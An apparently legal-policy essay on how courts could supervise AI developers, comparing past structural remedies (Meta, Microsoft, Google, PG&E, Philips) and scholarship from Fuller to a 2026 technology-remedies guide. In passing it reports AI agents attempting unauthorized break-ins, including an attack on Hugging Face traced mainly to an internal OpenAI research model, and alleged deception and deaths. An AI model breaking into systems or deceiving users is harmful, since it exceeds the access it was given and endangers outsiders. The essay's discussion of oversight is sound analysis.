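| Meta, housing ads | Unequal delivery of ads by sex and race | Variance targets; the parties | Guidehouse | Four years; software changes did not affect the measure | Explanation, talks, then court | Met targets in early 2023 and mid-2024 |
| Microsoft | Illegal protection of a monopoly | Faults in protocol documents; the technical committee | Three-member committee with staff | Eight and a half years; new Windows every few years | Longer oversight, contempt | Fewer old faults; effect on competition uncertain |
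| Google search | Illegal protection of a monopoly | Contract limits and data-sharing duties; the judge | Five-member committee | Six years; AI products change within months | Contempt | No data shared by late May 2026; both sides appealed |
| PG&E | Gas explosions and wildfires | State rules and PG&E's state-approved plan | Court's monitor | Five years; equipment lasts for decades | Stricter probation terms | Gas safety improved; deadly wildfires continued |
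| Philips | Breathing machines with degrading foam | Manufacturing rules; the FDA | Independent experts, then the FDA | Until the FDA allows sales; patients keep machines for years | Lost sales | Unclear |
| Meta, multistate | Harm to teenagers | Limits on age errors and late answers; the parties | Auditor and a committee of states | Ten years; apps change constantly | Corrective plan, then contempt | Too early to tell |
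| Meta, New Mexico | Harm to teenagers | 90 hours a month; the judge, at the state's request | Unclear | Unclear; apps change constantly | Contempt | Meta said it would appeal |
| OpenAI, Florida (requested) | Deaths, deception, break-ins | No stated standard for approving a model | Unnamed third party | Until the trial ends; new models every month or two | Contempt | No ruling reported |

Judges rarely set a technical safety limit themselves. Judge Alsup tried to set one for PG&E's trees and power lines but soon gave up most of the plan. The cases with measurable progress concerned Meta's housing ads, Microsoft's documents and PG&E's gas pipelines. In all three, the measure came from the parties, industry specialists or a committee of engineers.

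This is weak evidence that courts should leave such measures to others. There are only seven orders, and four came from settlements. A company accepts targets it expects to meet, so a good result may show only that the targets were easy. None of the cases had a comparison group. California's other large electric utilities might provide one for PG&E, since they went through the same droughts without a probation judge, but a fair comparison would have to allow for differences in terrain and equipment.

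### When one safety measure creates another danger

*The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978), is the classic account of what courts do badly. People affected by a court's decision take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments, and Fuller thought a task was unsuitable for courts if it made this participation meaningless. He had in mind "polycentric" problems, in which each part of the solution affects all the others. He compared them to a spider web, where pulling one strand spreads tension through the whole web, and pulling twice as hard produces a different pattern of tension, especially if a weak strand snaps.

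One of his examples was a court that sets prices. A higher price for aluminium would change the demand for many kinds of steel, plastic and wood. An increase of three cents a pound would affect different people from an increase of five cents, so the court could not know in advance whom it needed to hear.

His railway example is closer to AI safety. Suppose an injured person sues, and the court finds the railway negligent for not building an underpass at a crossing. If this crossing is like all the others, the ruling implies that the railway should build underpasses along the whole line. But building them might kill more people, for example in blasting accidents, than the crossings would. The court has then produced "an inept solution for a polycentric problem", and it is unlikely to discover the mistake in a lawsuit between one victim and one railway.

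Theil (2015), in *Polycentricity*, distinguishes what Fuller called polycentric problems from problems whose facts are hard to establish. The distinction is useful in AI cases. Estimating how often a model tries to break into other computers takes a lot of expertise, but the two sides can present evidence and a judge can decide who is more convincing. Deciding how often a chatbot should refuse medical questions is a more polycentric problem, even though it takes less expertise to see that it should sometimes refuse, because a refusal that protects one user withholds useful information from another.

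PG&E's power shut-offs fit Fuller's description closely. Cutting the power prevented fires but endangered people who relied on electrical medical equipment, and Alsup had heard from only a few of those affected. Microsoft's documents were much less polycentric, since correcting one did not make another worse. The housing ads were somewhere in between, because Meta's system narrowed the gaps between groups but also raised the cost of reaching people, which the agreed targets did not account for.

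Fuller saw only two suitable ways to solve strongly polycentric problems, direction by a manager and contract. The cases partly support him. A settlement is a kind of contract, and Meta's two settlements contain the most detailed numerical targets in the table. The Philips decree leaves the technical decisions to an agency, which can act more like a manager than a court can. But Fuller also stressed that almost every lawsuit has some polycentric elements, and that what matters is how important they are. A judge in an AI case could decide the issues with the fewest side effects, such as whether to ban unauthorized break-ins, and leave the parties to negotiate, or a regulator to set, the right balance between refusing too much and too little.

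### What the judge does not see

Donald Horowitz, a lawyer and social scientist, was more concerned about information. In *Courts and Social Policy* (1977), he studied how courts learn about social problems and what happens after they rule. He argued that courts deal with problems piecemeal, have to wait for someone to sue, are poorly equipped to find out how people behave, and have no routine way to review the effects of their decisions.

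Horowitz (1983), in *Decreeing Organizational Change*, applied this argument to orders that reorganize schools, prisons and mental hospitals. He wrote that such organizations depend on informal relationships that courts do not take into account, so orders can have unintended effects. He also feared that judges who act as managers would weaken the courts' traditional moral role, though seven cases are too few to test that.

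PG&E's tree work shows that his concern about information was justified. Eighteen months passed between Alsup's order and the monitor's report that crews were meeting much of the mileage target on low-risk lines. In the housing case, outside researchers discovered the extra cost of Meta's system because the official reviewer lacked the data to find it.

Informal relationships matter inside AI companies too. In May 2026, one team at OpenAI saw warning signs that managers needed to know about in July. A court order addressed to the company's officers would not by itself have gotten that information to those managers, but a reviewer who regularly talked to engineers on several teams might have made the connection.

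The PG&E case also shows that a court can overcome part of the problem. After the monitor reported where the crews were working, PG&E moved most of its enhanced tree work to the riskiest lines. But a reviewer has to be free to look for unexpected effects. PwC checked only whether Facebook's privacy controls worked as designed, and it missed the Cambridge Analytica affair.

### Judges with expert help

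The law professor Abram Chayes was more optimistic in *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976), a reply to a then-unpublished version of Fuller's article. He observed that federal judges were already supervising schools, prisons and businesses through orders that governed future conduct instead of compensating for past harm. Typically, a judge asks the two sides to draft an order. They bargain because each fears what the judge might otherwise impose. If the talks fail, or the agreement neglects people who are not in court, the judge can turn to special masters, outside experts or advisory committees.

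Chayes thought courts had several advantages in this work. Both sides have strong reasons to find information and challenge each other's evidence. A judge can adapt a general policy to one situation and change the order as experience accumulates. Judges are fairly well protected from political pressure and, unlike agencies, cannot ignore a complaint.

In the housing case, the bargaining went as he described, and Meta and the Justice Department agreed on 24 targets under the threat that their settlement would otherwise collapse. Bargaining failed in the Google case, so Judge Mehta had to write the judgment himself.

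Chayes's point about information holds only if both sides have some. Microsoft's rivals could test its documents against their own software, but someone suing an AI developer cannot examine an unreleased model unless the court orders access. Chayes also assumed that the parties represented most of the interests at stake. But when Jane Doe asked a court to keep her alleged stalker off ChatGPT, he was not a party to the case.

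Chayes called his list of advantages one-sided and said his evidence was little more than impressionistic. He wondered whether a judge without specialist training could make the necessary predictions, even with expert help. He thought courts had done reasonably well at redrawing electoral districts but had achieved mixed results at best in desegregating schools. One possible reason for the difference is that anyone can count the people in a district, and the housing case had the same advantage once the parties had agreed on a formula.

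### Letting the defendant set and revise its targets

*Destabilization Rights* (Sabel and Simon, 2004) reports that by 2004 courts were increasingly writing "experimentalist" orders, which state general goals and let the defendant choose its methods. Older decrees tried to list everything the defendant's staff had to do and were hard to change. Under the newer orders, the defendant commits to targets, measures its results by an agreed procedure, compares them with the results of similar institutions, and revises the goals and measures with the people affected.

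The court mainly unsettles an institution that has failed for years and that ordinary politics does not reach. The people who have to meet the new standards then do most of the drafting. The judge therefore needs less technical knowledge and is less open to the complaint that judges are acting as product managers.

This approach works well when developers replace their models, because everyone expects the targets to change. It can also satisfy the requirement for specific terms if the court adopts each new target as an order, as a court did with Meta's housing targets in January 2023.

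PG&E's wildfire targets show the main risk, since the company could largely meet its own plan while its lines still started deadly fires. An order for an AI developer would need a minimum safety standard that the developer could not weaken without the judge's approval, such as a limit on the rate of attempted break-ins. The developer could then choose its own methods and set stricter targets.

An AI developer would be harder to compare with its peers. Sabel and Simon studied schools, prisons, police forces, housing authorities and mental health institutions, of which there are many. Only about five companies develop frontier models, and they have commercial reasons to keep their internal test results secret. A reviewer could run the same tests on several companies' public models and publish the scores, but this would reveal little about models still in development.

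Sabel and Simon admit that their claims remain inconclusive and rest on casual observation, as Chayes's did. *Courts As Institutional Reformers* (2017) adds a comparison with bankruptcy, in which judges oversee the restructuring of failing organizations. The comparison is good evidence that courts can supervise at least some complex businesses. But bankruptcy judges and creditors can express most of what they care about in money, and AI safety has no similar common unit.

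### What would transfer from social media

*Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute and two partner organizations, is the most detailed recent guide to such orders. Chapman, Cooper and colleagues reviewed nearly 100 earlier remedies in fields such as privacy, tobacco, opioids and policing, interviewed practitioners, and held a meeting of more than 60 lawyers, officials and researchers.

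One of the guide's partners, Tech Justice Law, represents plaintiffs in chatbot lawsuits, so the guide is not neutral. The evidence comes mostly from the texts of the orders and the views of people who work on such cases. This evidence is more useful for learning what courts can order than for judging whether those orders work.

Chapman and colleagues divide the remedies into three types and recommend combining all three. Harm prevention remedies change the product or the way the company uses data. Harm mitigation remedies give users tools to avoid or report problems. Governance remedies change how the company makes decisions and who checks them. The last column below covers how well some of these remedies would work for a general-purpose AI model that can also act as an agent.

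| Type | Remedy for social media or chatbots | Use for a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Ban on specific unsafe features | Works for tools and permissions, less well for learned behaviour |
| Prevention | Safer default settings | Works for customers, but staff could change the settings during internal tests |
| Mitigation | User and parental controls | Can help users, but not outsiders whom an agent attacks |
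| Mitigation | Reporting system with response deadlines | Works if people who are not customers can also report |
| Governance | Bonuses that do not reward the harmful practice | Works, for example by not rewarding staff for skipping a safety test |
| Governance | Public archive of documents from the lawsuit | Works if the court removes details that would help attackers |
| Governance | Year-long experiments on users | Works for common harms to users, but not for rare attacks |
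| Governance | Independent monitor and audits | Works if the audits keep up with new models |

They leave employee training off their list of general recommendations because they found no evidence that it leads to better product design, although privacy orders often require it. An AI developer might well offer training in a settlement, since it is cheap and easy to document.

A company can comply with an order to provide a safety tool even if it hides the tool in a settings menu. Chapman and colleagues therefore want companies to prove that their tools reduce the harm in question. For example, if Instagram offers a filter for unwanted messages, it would have to show that people who switch it on receive fewer of them. This test is sensible, but people who switch on a filter may differ from those who don't. To measure the filter's effect properly, the company would have to offer it to a random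 group of users first.

A *holdout experiment* applies the same idea to many design changes at once. The company exempts a group of users from its changes for at least 12 months, then compares them with everyone else. This can reveal slow effects that a two-week trial would miss. In 2022 Meta estimated that 7.4% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week were on it late at night. If a change halved that rate, there would be about 370 late-night users among 10,000 teenagers with the change and 740 among 10,000 without it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

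Rare harms are much harder to measure. Suppose something terrible happens to one in 100,000 users a year, and a new safeguard halves the rate. With a million users in each group, we would expect five cases a year with the safeguard and ten without it. But if the safeguard had no effect and the expected number was ten in both groups, a gap of five or more would still appear by chance about 31% of the time.

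Holdouts also raise other problems for a general-purpose model. Developers replace their models so quickly that users in a year-long holdout would be stuck with a very old one. If the old model lacked an important safeguard, it would be wrong to keep people on it for an experiment. And when an agent attacks another company, the victim may not be a user, so dividing users into groups does not help. A reviewer could instead give the old and new models the same simulated tasks, although such tests also have limits.

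The monitor is the easiest part of the guide to apply to AI. Chapman and colleagues propose a permanent team from several disciplines that reports to the court or another authority. It could investigate, inspect records, interview employees and supervise audits timed to the company's product cycle. It could also influence what the company measures, a power Guidehouse lacked in the housing case. But Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that monitors have had uneven results in police reform.

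They also want evidence that does not depend on the company, such as regular user surveys. Surveys could help show whether people are becoming dependent on a chatbot. For break-ins by AI agents, the monitor would do better to collect reports from companies that host software and investigate attacks.

This kind of measurement needs years of attention, and the guide suggests that attorneys general and regulators are better placed to oversee it than private plaintiffs. By that reasoning, Florida would be better suited than the Raine family to seek a broad order on AI testing. The family could still seek specific changes to how ChatGPT handles conversations about suicide.

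### Damages, deletion and bans on release

In *Remedies for Robots* (2019), Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey argued that ordering a robot to behave is much harder than ordering a person to. A robot cannot obey a legal command until someone translates it into code, which is especially difficult if the robot learns and changes its own behaviour. They also warned that punishing the owner or designer may not improve anything if that person did nothing wrong.

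The same gap appears when a judge orders a developer to stop its model from entering computers without permission, so a redesign order needs a test of whether the redesign worked. The judge may then have to choose between experts who disagree about the test. Damages, deletion and bans each avoid part of that difficulty.

Damages require the least technical foresight from courts. The judge or jury decides what happened, who was responsible and how much the victim lost. The developer, who knows the model best, then decides how to prevent the harm from recurring. The threat of another lawsuit applies to every later model without the court having to amend an order. But victims first have to discover that an AI system harmed them and prove it. A company could also cause more damage than it can pay for.

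Chapman and colleagues argue that damages alone did not change entrenched practices in the tobacco, pharmaceutical and e-cigarette industries, and that rich companies can absorb the cost. They recommend combining damages with orders about conduct. Their examples do not prove that such orders changed these practices, because regulation and public attitudes changed in the same years. The case for combining the two is stronger for catastrophic risks, since compensation comes too late to prevent the first disaster.

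A court or agency can also order a company to delete data and the models it built from them. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete models developed with users' photos. Chapman and colleagues recommend making a company delete the data and models, or give up the benefits, when it collected the data unlawfully. The remedy fits that wrong well because a company should not keep what it gained by breaking the law. It also doesn't require a judge to decide how dangerous the model is.

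Deletion is a poor remedy for dangerous behaviour. It removes the model's harmless uses along with the harmful ones, and the developer can train a similar model from lawful data. A court would find it hard to confirm that no copies remain, and could not recall a model whose parameters anyone can download. Deletion can also destroy evidence. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI locked away the parameters of the research model that was mostly responsible. A court would usually do better to order this than deletion, because it keeps the model out of use while investigators can still study it.

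A ban on release is easy to check and gives the developer a strong reason to fix the problem quickly. It also protects the public while engineers work on it, as the sales restrictions on Philips were meant to do. But a ban deprives people of a product that may be mostly useful, and some will turn to a rival's model that is no safer. It also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came mainly from an internal research model.

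To cover that danger, the ban would have to include internal use of models with access to tools. That would stop some of the research needed to make these models safer, unless the judge made an exception for supervised tests. A temporary ban of this kind could give the parties time to agree on a redesign. To decide when to lift it, the judge would still need much the same tests and reviewer as for a redesign order.
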